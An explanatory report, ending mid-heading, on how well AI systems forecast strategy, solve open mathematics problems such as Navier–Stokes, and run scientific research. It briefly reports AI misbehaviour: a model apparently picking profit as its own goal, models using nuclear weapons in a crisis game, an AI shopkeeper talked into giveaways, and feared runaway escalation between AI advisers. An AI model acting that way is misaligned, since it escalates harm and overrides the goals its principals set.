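Felipe Csaszar and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people at predicting which of 30 American technology ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The ventures had launched after the models' training ended. Each model compared the ventures in pairs, and the researchers combined its choices into a predicted ranking from most to least money raised. The people were 346 experienced managers recruited online and three investors with MBAs.

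The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking of ventures that had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. It put nearly four in five pairs of ventures in the right order. The human rankings had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45. Combining human and AI judgements didn't beat the best model alone.

This is a large difference, and the forecasts came before the outcomes. But with only 30 ventures, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the top score among several models is usually partly luck. Managers recruited online are also much easier to beat than superforecasters or investors who specialise in such ventures. Predicting how much money a campaign will raise mostly requires judging what appeals to backers, and a model that is good at this may still be unable to run the company.

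## What does strategy need beyond accurate forecasts?

A government considering sanctions on a rival needs to know how likely war is, and also whether sanctions would make it more or less likely. The evidence so far suggests that AI systems are worse at the second kind of forecast. The government also has to decide what it wants, think of options, understand its rival, bargain, and use secret information.

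### Do sanctions lead to war?

Suppose a foreign ministry has records of 100 crises, 50 severe and 50 mild. Governments imposed sanctions in 80% of the severe crises and 20% of the mild ones. War followed 70% of the severe crises and 20% of the mild ones, and these rates were the same whether or not governments imposed sanctions.

| | Sanctions | No sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crises | 28 wars in 40 (70%) | 7 wars in 10 (70%) |
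| Mild crises | 2 wars in 10 (20%) | 8 wars in 40 (20%) |
| All crises | 30 wars in 50 (60%) | 15 wars in 50 (30%) |

Sanctions do not change the risk of war. If governments had sanctioned every crisis, or none, 45% would still have ended in war. War is twice as common in sanctioned crises because governments mostly impose sanctions when a crisis is already dangerous.

Strategy needs causal forecasts, which estimate what sanctions would change, as well as conditional forecasts, which estimate how often war follows sanctions. Suppose war follows 60% of sanctioned crises and 30% of an equal number of others. In a forecasting contest, answering with those rates earns an average Brier score of 0.225, while answering 45% every time earns about 0.248 (lower is better). But if sanctions are only a warning sign of war and not a cause, the better forecaster could still give a minister terrible advice,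 such as dropping the sanctions to halve the risk.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives a real example. Claude Opus 5 estimated a 62% chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage if the United States passed a law pausing advanced AI training by the end of 2026, and an 8% chance if it didn't. In the model's reasoning, the law was so unlikely (1.5%) that only a great shock could bring it about, and that shock, rather than the pause, would probably cause the damage.

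One remedy is to compare similar cases, as in the rows of the table. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI system could do this on a large scale by making a forecast for every combination of, say, ten yes-or-no conditions. That would take 1,024 forecasts, far too many for people but easy for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The method also corrects only for conditions that someone has thought to list.

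FutureSearch tells its system to imagine advising someone about to make a decision. It says this works when one specific person decides, supplies the background, acts soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Those conditions fit a charity awarding a grant, but not sanctions, which a whole government debates and can later lift. FutureSearch says its system has a good record on ordinary forecasting questions and finds the system's causal reasoning convincing, but it gives no test of the causal forecasts.

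### Replaying history in Freeciv

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. A year later, its experts told Astral Codex Ten that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and that they expected a better measurement within a few months.

Causal questions are harder to score because history happens only once. The Institute's answer is Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, develop technology, trade and fight. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, describe the method:

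1. Computer-controlled civilisations play the first 60 turns.
2. The researchers save the game and give each model a written report on it.
3. They copy the saved game and change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury.
4. The changed game continues, and the researchers score the models' forecasts against what happens in it.

Lee and colleagues tried this with the extra gold and with a switch to a republican government. On average, telling the models about the change improved the forecasts of all nine. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored 0.360 on the games with a new government, which is worse than its 0.169 on ordinary games and the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations. The tests also lack a useful human baseline, since the ten people who tried some ordinary questions about the game didn't clearly beat an uninformed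 guess.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger version with eleven models and 475 game worlds. It compared each changed game with an unchanged copy, and included placebo changes that should have had almost no effect. A model scored 1 for predicting the effects exactly and 0 for predicting no effect. If a change really added 10 cities and the model predicted 25, the model would be off by 15 and score 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

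All eleven models scored below zero in the main test, with scores ranging from −0.65 to −0.08 (Claude Opus 5). A program that always predicted no change would have beaten all of them. Most models got the direction of the effect right more often than chance, but they revised their forecasts too much, changing them about as much for placebos as for real changes.

In forecasts about the game Freeciv, GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and 0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and typical patterns. A perfectly informed forecaster would have scored about 0.39. Much of the model's weakness was therefore that it didn't know how the game works. Nobody has such a manual for international politics, and real governments are probably harder to predict than Freeciv's civilisations, which follow fixed rules.

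The effects of new kinds of action are especially hard to forecast. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which uses simulators of real systems, every model forecast well when conditions repeated earlier patterns and much worse when conditions were new. The leading language models still did best overall. Outside simulations, even the reference answer used to check a forecast is an estimate. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) used earlier data to estimate what users of the Chinese platform Weibo would have done without each of five policy changes.

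### Looking years ahead

Strategy often depends on events so far in the future that nobody has yet been able to score forecasts of them. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether American respiratory infections would halve by 2040, it gave a 7% chance, a forecast he can't check until then.

Past decades are a poor test of an ordinary model's forecasting, because its training data includes what happened. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked about economic growth. Most modern models could identify which years had been strong. *Vintage Large Language Models* proposes a cleaner test, which is to train a model on text up to 2019 and measure how well it forecasts the next five years, including the course of the pandemic once the first evidence appears.

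More capable models may be worse at some long-range forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested about 28 models on forecasting quantities that grow faster and faster until something breaks the trend. For American measles outbreaks between 1928 and 1962, stronger models gave better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones 20 weeks ahead. Their high-end estimates rose too far as the growth continued. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian hyperinflation, its response mentioned that a currency reform might end it, but its forecast still followed the trend and was too high by a factor of about seven million.

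This failure did not show up on yes-or-no questions, the only kind most forecasting contests use. The finding is worrying for strategy because arms races and economic booms can also grow fast and then suddenly reverse. But the models predate the strongest systems of late 2026, and telling them what the numbers represented removed the problem for COVID-19, though not for hyperinflation.

The human standard for long-range political forecasts may not be very high. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's well-known 2021 forecast. Its technical predictions held up, while its political and geopolitical ones mostly didn't.

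### Choosing goals and inventing options

Forecasts can't settle what a government should want. RAND, an American think tank, gives the example of officials deciding how to position NATO forces in Poland. Its forecasters turn this decision into a question about how likely Russia is to invade a Baltic state by 2027, and then into smaller questions, such as how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces. By that point, someone has already decided that deterring an invasion matters more than, say, the cost of the troops.

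AI can help people find a goal they share. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model draft statements for groups that disagreed about British politics. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, although the mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. Models are less reliable when nobody tells them what matters. GPT-5 apparently chose profit as its goal in the battery simulation. Players in the border crisis used nuclear weapons once researchers told one side to win.

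The best evidence that AI can suggest useful options also comes from Freeciv. Li, Yu and colleagues used trial runs of the game to test an AI player's own plans and plans suggested by other models, then picked those that did best. In further runs, the picks scored 2.36 points higher on average when the candidates included the other models' suggestions. In one game, the player had mistaken a possible loss for a certain one. Claude Opus 5 spotted the error and had the player spend its remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities.

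The models that forecast best did not give the best advice. Kimi K3 forecast trends better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's advice raised the player's average score, while Kimi's lowered it. This comparison used only 36 game worlds, but it directly supports the view that strategy needs more than accurate forecasts.

All of those plans stayed within the game's rules, but a statesman may need a move that nobody has considered. Models may also keep suggesting similar ideas. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that writers who received ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that resembled each other more. Predictability matters more in geopolitics than in fiction, because a rival government could ask the same model what to expect.

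### Reading rivals, bargaining and using secrets

Games provide the strongest evidence that AI can read an opponent, since Ataraxos inferred hidden Stratego pieces well enough to beat a champion. The evidence from politics is less encouraging. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, expert forecasters who reviewed AI agents' work found the agents weakest at judging leaders' incentives and whether leaders would follow through on stated plans. In Freeciv, GLM-5.3 was the best model at forecasting quantities but did no better than chance at telling which civilisations were aggressive or keen on trade.

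Rivals also adapt. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any human. Researchers had used another program to search for KataGo's weaknesses, and Pelrine learned to exploit one. A hostile state would have good reason to look for similar weaknesses in a rival's AI adviser.

AI's record in persuasion is much stronger. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. These results are impressive because the AI beat specialists and the donors gave real money.

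Bargaining between governments is harder than raising money because the diplomat on the other side has instructions, expects manipulation and can consult colleagues before agreeing. An AI negotiator would also have to resist persuasion itself. When Anthropic let Claude run a small office shop in 2025, employees talked it into discounts and free goods. That model is old by now, but a foreign ministry would want evidence that newer ones can resist pressure from professional negotiators.

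Secret information is probably the hardest part to assess from outside. In May 2026 RAND's forecasting system gave Iran's regime a 20% chance of falling or being replaced by the end of the year, higher than many experts would have said. The system used no classified intelligence, according to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*. Lacking secret information may matter less than it seems. In 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported, citing unpublished figures, that superforecasters using public information had been about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secrets.

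Acting on secret intelligence requires more than forecasting. An adviser has to judge whether an intercepted message is meant to deceive and whether acting on it would reveal the source. Models have few public examples to learn from because governments keep most such cases classified.

### Do machines predict while people judge?

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that people become more important in war as machines make prediction easier. A prediction is useful only with good data and with judgement, which they define as deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Machines can take over tasks where the data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics. Strategy usually involves poor data and disputed goals, so it remains a human task.

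Their point about goals still looks right. A government that lets a model rank its goals has made a judgement by choosing that model, since models differ widely in how readily they recommend force. But the division of labour is less clear than it was in 2022, because language models now also propose plans, argue for them and criticise other people's. Freeciv provides some evidence that this helps.

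Forecasters often use "judgement" differently, to mean a feel for how events tend to go. *Telling the Future* argues that AI is worse than people at this, but that it matters less than its author once believed. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. He now suspects the harder problem is working out how to use forecasts in decisions, which is close to what Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted.

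### Can a machine learn war from past wars?

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen make a stronger objection in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023). They argue that machine learning is inductive, meaning it extends patterns from past cases. Commanders need abduction, which means finding the best explanation for a few ambiguous clues in a situation that may have no precedent. Since these are different kinds of reasoning, they conclude that more data or computing power can't make machine learning capable of abduction.

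Some of the 2026 results are what they would expect. Models kept projecting growth after the trend had broken, and Li, Yu and colleagues describe them as competent at extending trends but weak at simulating causes. But Claude's reasoning about insurers and the Strait of Hormuz seems to go beyond extending a trend. Sol also predicted the effects of changes in Freeciv better when it wrote and ran its own simulation of the game. So the weakness is real, but a better method can reduce it without a new kind of machine, at least in a world with known rules.

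This evidence doesn't show that AI systems will never match human commanders at abductive reasoning. Commanders who reason abductively can still reach the wrong explanation, so an AI system could match them without being good at it in absolute terms.

### Strategy at machine speed

In *AI as Strategist* (2026), RAND researcher Michael Mazarr imagines governments that let AI models guide their policies, mostly against other governments' models. He ran scenarios in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini responded to each other's moves and then discussed the results. Based on these, he expects strategy to become a continuous contest in which AI agents make dozens of moves a day, probing for advantages. Even models that understand the risk of escalation could keep escalating in response to each other, and leaders might hesitate to intervene because events were moving too fast for them.

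Mazarr calls his evidence anecdotal, and some actions, such as sending a fleet across an ocean, will still take days however fast the models run. His worry is more plausible for cyberattacks, financial measures and public threats, which can move much faster. The Freeciv results add to this worry, because two AI advisers that overreact to meaningless changes could each treat the other's overreaction as a real threat.

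He also doubts that leaders will ever hand over strategic decisions completely. A more likely danger may be what he calls "cognitive surrender", in which tired or uncertain people keep the formal power to decide but stop thinking for themselves.

### What governments actually use

There is still little public evidence of governments taking strategic advice from language models. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often consulted ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. His spokesman said he didn't give them security-sensitive information. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a system that uses language models and other AI to help military staff plan campaigns and test the plans in simulations. These cases show that officials want such advice, but not that it improves their decisions.

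The Economist reports that governments and international bodies have a longer record with models built only to forecast conflict. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, which predicts political violence up to six months ahead from past violence and other indicators. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted a similar system called VIEWS. These models can help an agency decide where to send food or observers. But an agency that wants to know whether observers would reduce the violence faces the same problem as the ministry with its sanctions, because it tends to send observers where violence is already likely.

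## Can AI solve open problems in mathematics?

AI systems have begun to solve problems that had been open for decades, including one of the most famous in mathematics. Mathematics suits them unusually well because there is a definite test for whether a proof works, even when nobody yet knows the answer to the problem. The results of late 2026 are strong evidence that AI can solve problems people have already stated precisely, but much weaker evidence that it can find new problems worth solving or explain why the answers are true.

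### What makes mathematics the best case

Nobody knows whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mathematicians agree that a valid proof or a single counterexample would settle the question. An AI system can also try thousands of proofs without a laboratory, patients or a long wait for results.

OpenAI's 2022 paper *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* compared this kind of mathematics to games for the same reason. OpenAI trained its program on the program's own proofs, keeping only those that had passed a computer check. After eight rounds, the program could prove 41.2% of a set of high-school competition problems, up from a previous best of 29.3%. Four years later, OpenAI was testing its models on research problems.

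### What does a formal proof guarantee?

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Ordinary proofs skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, and the skipped steps can contain mistakes. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier steps, the definitions and a short list of basic assumptions, so a proof that passes is about as certain as anything in mathematics.

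A person still has to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. If someone translating a theorem about a fluid under a smooth force forgot to require that the force be smooth, Lean would accept a proof of a much easier theorem. Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, but a computer can't do it alone.

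A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying proof in English is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked the model for the same argument in Lean. It used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, so Lean accepted the proof even though the English version was wrong.

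### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The main equation is Newton's second law applied to each small piece of fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a piece of fluid. The right side is the sum of the push from pressure, the friction that evens out differences in speed, and the outside force. A second equation is the condition that the fluid can't be compressed.

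The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, an event mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. Real fluids are made of molecules and can't reach infinite speed, so a blowup would be a failure of the equations. Plus Magazine notes that engineers can keep using them anyway. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

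Clay's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Under statements A and B, blowup never happens when there is no outside force, while under C and D it can happen when there is a smooth one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people mean the unforced versions when they talk about the problem. Those versions remain open, as *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) explains.

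Allowing a force may seem to make the problem easy, since one could pick almost any motion and define f as whatever makes the equation balance. The difficulty is that f has to stay smooth while the speed of the fluid goes to infinity. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, and in Part II of the same work, explain how OpenAI's proof manages this:

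1. It starts with a spinning vortex that shrinks and speeds up. The vortex nearly satisfies the equations, but the part left over would require an infinite force.
2. It adds small pulses of rapidly oscillating motion. Their velocities average out to almost nothing, but the momentum they carry does not, and it cancels the worst of what is left over.
3. The pulses create smaller errors of their own. Further rounds of correction reduce these until the remainder is smooth, and that remainder is the outside force f.

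The vortex can reach infinite speed without infinite energy because it shrinks fast enough. When the core's radius is about λ, its length is about λ^(1−δ) and its speed is about λ^(−1−δ), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. The core's volume is about λ² × λ^(1−δ) = λ^(3−δ). Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core's energy is about λ^(3−δ) × λ^(−2−2δ) = λ^(1−3δ). As λ shrinks to zero, the speed goes to infinity but the energy in the core goes to zero.

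### 10,000 agents and 88 hours

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work began on 1 September, after staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI had been training a new internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, for only a few days. The company set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem, with separate groups trying to prove and disprove smoothness in Navier–Stokes. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

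OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including whether solutions to the Euler equations, which describe a frictionless fluid, can blow up without an outside force. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found that they can. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It used its Codex tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

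A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

If this account is right, people supplied none of the mathematics directly, so the AI did much more than help experts. But people made most of the strategic decisions. They chose the Euler equations as an easier problem to try, judged from the result that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, and decided when the groups should share ideas. OpenAI's announcement is the only detailed account of how the agents worked, since the papers describe no method.

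### The dispute over credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released proofs of several related results. He had worked on them with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, in a personal collaboration that used models from both companies. Their main result was that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Progress had been slow for most of a year, then very fast from mid-August. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", but Lean verified it a week after they obtained the result.

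The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about this work. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's approach, and whether its model had benefited from drafts they had stored in Codex. He also alleged that Bubeck had pushed to leave Alpöge off any joint paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations false and inflammatory, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with the forced Euler result. It says that its staff and agents did not see the pair's work before it was released, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of OpenAI products helped improve its models.

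That possibility affects how impressive the result is and who should get the credit. A model that had learned from the pair's drafts would have had a head start on a closely related problem. The public evidence so far can't settle whether it did. OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and its Euler result is a different theorem because it involves no outside force.

According to Quanta Magazine, both groups relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years showing how to produce blowups with rough forces. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa combined infinitely many layers of fluid motion, each smooth by itself, but the total force was not smooth. The groups may have drawn more on the general approach than on the details, since Lei and Ren describe OpenAI's pulses as a different mechanism from the layers. Experts were also getting close.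 Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved.

### Has anyone checked the proof?

Four days after the announcement, no independent verification had been peer-reviewed, according to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026). By 22 September, mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was technically correct, largely because of the Lean version. In November, *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (Zhang, 2026) stated that specialists were still verifying the proof.

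Bastounis and colleagues found that parts of the Lean proof don't match the 166-page paper. In one case, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. In another, the Lean version proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different argument. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other.

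This is a fair point about the paper, but it hardly casts doubt on the result. A smooth function has derivatives of every order, so needing one more derivative is often harmless. Readers who only want to know whether C and D are true can probably rely on Lean, provided the formal statement is right, but those who want to reuse the paper's methods should check each step.

Lei and Ren, both at Fudan University in Shanghai, have produced the most substantial outside study so far. They call OpenAI's work "a major advance" and claim no original mathematics of their own. Their study rewrites the proof in a more readable form, in two parts totaling more than 280 pages. It isn't a formal review, but writing it would probably have exposed any serious gap in the argument.

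### How many of the 4,000 problems did AI solve?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased internal model. They cover fields from number theory to statistical physics and include a claimed solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

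Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others within a day of their release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two depended on it. Such mistakes can spread when one model writes many related papers.

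If each family counts as one solved problem, the success rate is 372 ÷ 4,000, or about 9%. Dividing 722 by 4,000 would give 18%, but that counts some results more than once. The 9% is itself uncertain in both directions:

- Some proofs may be wrong, and some results may already be known or may only be partial progress.
- One family may settle several of the original problems, which would make the true rate higher.
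- The rate depends on how hard the 4,000 problems were, and a list with many obscure questions would be easier than a list of famous ones.

A stricter count would include only results with formal proofs. OpenAI said it had formalised many of the proofs and would add more. Techno-Science puts the formalised share at about 42% of the main results, or roughly 156 families. Counting only those would lower the success rate to about 4%, although many of the unformalised proofs are probably correct too.

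OpenAI says the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as long, each success took closer to 32 hours, which is still very little for a research result. OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as "unverified" until they can replicate the results with the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI has not published the prompts.

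A 9% success rate on the 4,000 problems is hard to judge by human standards without a baseline, such as the share that a group of specialists could solve in the same time.

### Proof without understanding

Many mathematicians object that an answer is only part of what they want. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was not written for humans and, as it stood, didn't teach them much. Both spoke in September, before most of the rewriting. Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

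Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had hoped AI would serve mathematicians as the microscope serves biologists. He worries that companies use it to produce answers without insight into why an approach works. He says they also rarely publish failed approaches, although these often lead to later breakthroughs. Before the October release, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers can't use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

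Understanding can come after a proof, and in this case some already has. Lei and Ren devised a new model that explains the core of the vortex more clearly, and they simplified some of the later steps. Zhang says the paper already offers fresh ideas. A correct answer is also useful before anyone understands it, because mathematicians no longer need to spend years trying to prove the opposite. The complaint that the proof taught mathematicians nothing was reasonable in September but looks overstated two months later. However, people did the explaining, so the episode is still weak evidence that AI can explain such proofs.

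The objection about choosing problems is harder to answer. OpenAI's agents began work on Navier–Stokes 26 years after the Clay Institute put it on its list. They must have chosen many smaller problems on the way to the proof, but they could judge each one by whether it helped reach a fixed goal. A mathematician who poses a new question has no such test and may wait decades to learn whether it leads anywhere.

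## Can AI carry out research in the experimental and computational sciences?

AI systems can now do several steps of a research project well, and in some kinds of computing research they can complete a whole project without help. But people still choose the question in almost every published case, and there is little evidence that AI can tell which results are worth having. Experimental results also can't be checked as quickly or with as much certainty as formal mathematical proofs.

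Research has roughly six steps: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, running it, interpreting the result and persuading other scientists. An AI system could be excellent at one of these steps and useless at another. Research into the cause of stomach ulcers involved all six. In the early 1980s, when most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and acid, Barry Marshall and a colleague asked why patients' stomachs so often contained the same curved bacteria, and suspected that the bacteria caused the disease. Marshall tested this by drinking some, and his stomach became inflamed. Inflammation is not an ulcer, so the result was open to interpretation, and most doctors took about another decade to accept the idea.

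### How does Co-Scientist choose a hypothesis?

Google's Co-Scientist is mainly a system for forming hypotheses. It runs many copies of the Gemini model in a harness that gives each copy a role. A scientist types in a goal, such as finding a new treatment for a type of leukaemia. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a repeating cycle:

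1. Generation agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, partly by staging debates.
2. A Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis and searches the web for evidence against it.
3. A Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time.
4. An Evolution agent rewrites hypotheses to improve them.
5. A Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the wins and losses and passes them on to the others.

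Each hypothesis gets an Elo rating based on its wins and losses, as in chess. Under the standard formula, a hypothesis rated A beats one rated B with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a hypothesis with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of the time.

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a similar system with an "Innovator", a "Pragmatist" and a "Contrarian". According to the paper, such systems include critics because a single model tends to confirm its own ideas. *TianJi* (2026) applies much the same design to atmospheric science.

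Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's ratings rose the longer it ran. The ratings come from tournaments between hypotheses in which another copy of the model picks the winners, whereas the rules decide who wins a game of chess. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that these tournaments usually amount to one model grading another, so a rising rating may only mean that the hypotheses sound better to Gemini.

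Rankings by human experts were less decisive. The experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals they had written themselves, and Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would average 2.5, and with only 11 goals a difference that small could easily be luck. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

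### From 30 drug candidates to one

Laboratory tests are better evidence because their results don't depend on how persuasive a hypothesis is. In the main test, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five candidates from its top 30, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. Some evidence already supported all three. One, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial in patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment.

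Co-Scientist then had to suggest drugs with no earlier evidence of working against this cancer. Experts picked three to test, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table shows how much KIRA6 was needed to halve the cells' growth or survival, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| Leukaemia line KG-1a | 10 |
| Leukaemia line NOMO-1 | 144 |
| Non-cancerous control line TK6 | 180 |
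| Leukaemia line HL-60 | 870 |
| Leukaemia line MOLM-13 | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines needed about five and ten times more KIRA6 than the control cells did, so a dose that stopped those cancers would probably harm healthy cells first. The drug looks promising for one kind of leukaemia at most. It is also hard to tell how much Co-Scientist contributed without knowing how many of the oncologists' own ideas would have worked. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results support only the claim that the system, guided by experts, produced candidates that worked under particular laboratory conditions.

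In another test, experts selected three of Co-Scientist's suggestions for treating liver scarring, and drugs based on two of them reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers. One of the drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to reduce scarring.

In the third test, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. They had worked out the answer but not yet published it. The system's top-ranked hypothesis, produced in two days, was correct: the DNA travels in shells that attach to tails from different viruses, which lets it enter different bacteria. This is impressive, but the system had a large clue. New Scientist reported that the researchers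 had given it their 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Penadés said that the parts of the answer had already been published and that the system had put them together.

### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, built its system Robin to handle later steps as well. In 2025 its researchers used Robin to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear waste, and suggested drugs to try. People ran the tests, then Robin analysed the data, proposed a follow-up experiment and suggested more drugs. Its best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

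Using one experiment to choose the next is a real advance over listing ideas. However, the tests used only cells in a dish. The suggestion of ripasudil was also more sensible than surprising, because biologists already used a related drug when growing these cells.

Kosmos, Robin's successor from FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific, works on existing data. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and it spends up to 12 hours alternating between reading papers and analysing the data. Its agents use a shared record to build on each other's findings. In an average run, Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code.

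Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues (2025), who built the AI system Kosmos, had independent scientists check 102 statements from its reports. The scientists upheld 85% of the statements about data analysis and 82% of those about the literature, but only 58% of those that interpreted the results. Only 19 statements were interpretations, so the true rate for interpretations could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Even so, scientists should probably trust the data analysis in a Kosmos report more than the interpretation.

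Mitchener and colleagues credit Kosmos with seven discoveries, three of which matched findings that human scientists had made but that Kosmos had not accessed during its runs. Outside laboratories have published few attempts to repeat the results of such systems. In August 2026, *Autonomous Research Agents* still treated Co-Scientist's laboratory tests as a rare case.

### Claude's proteins

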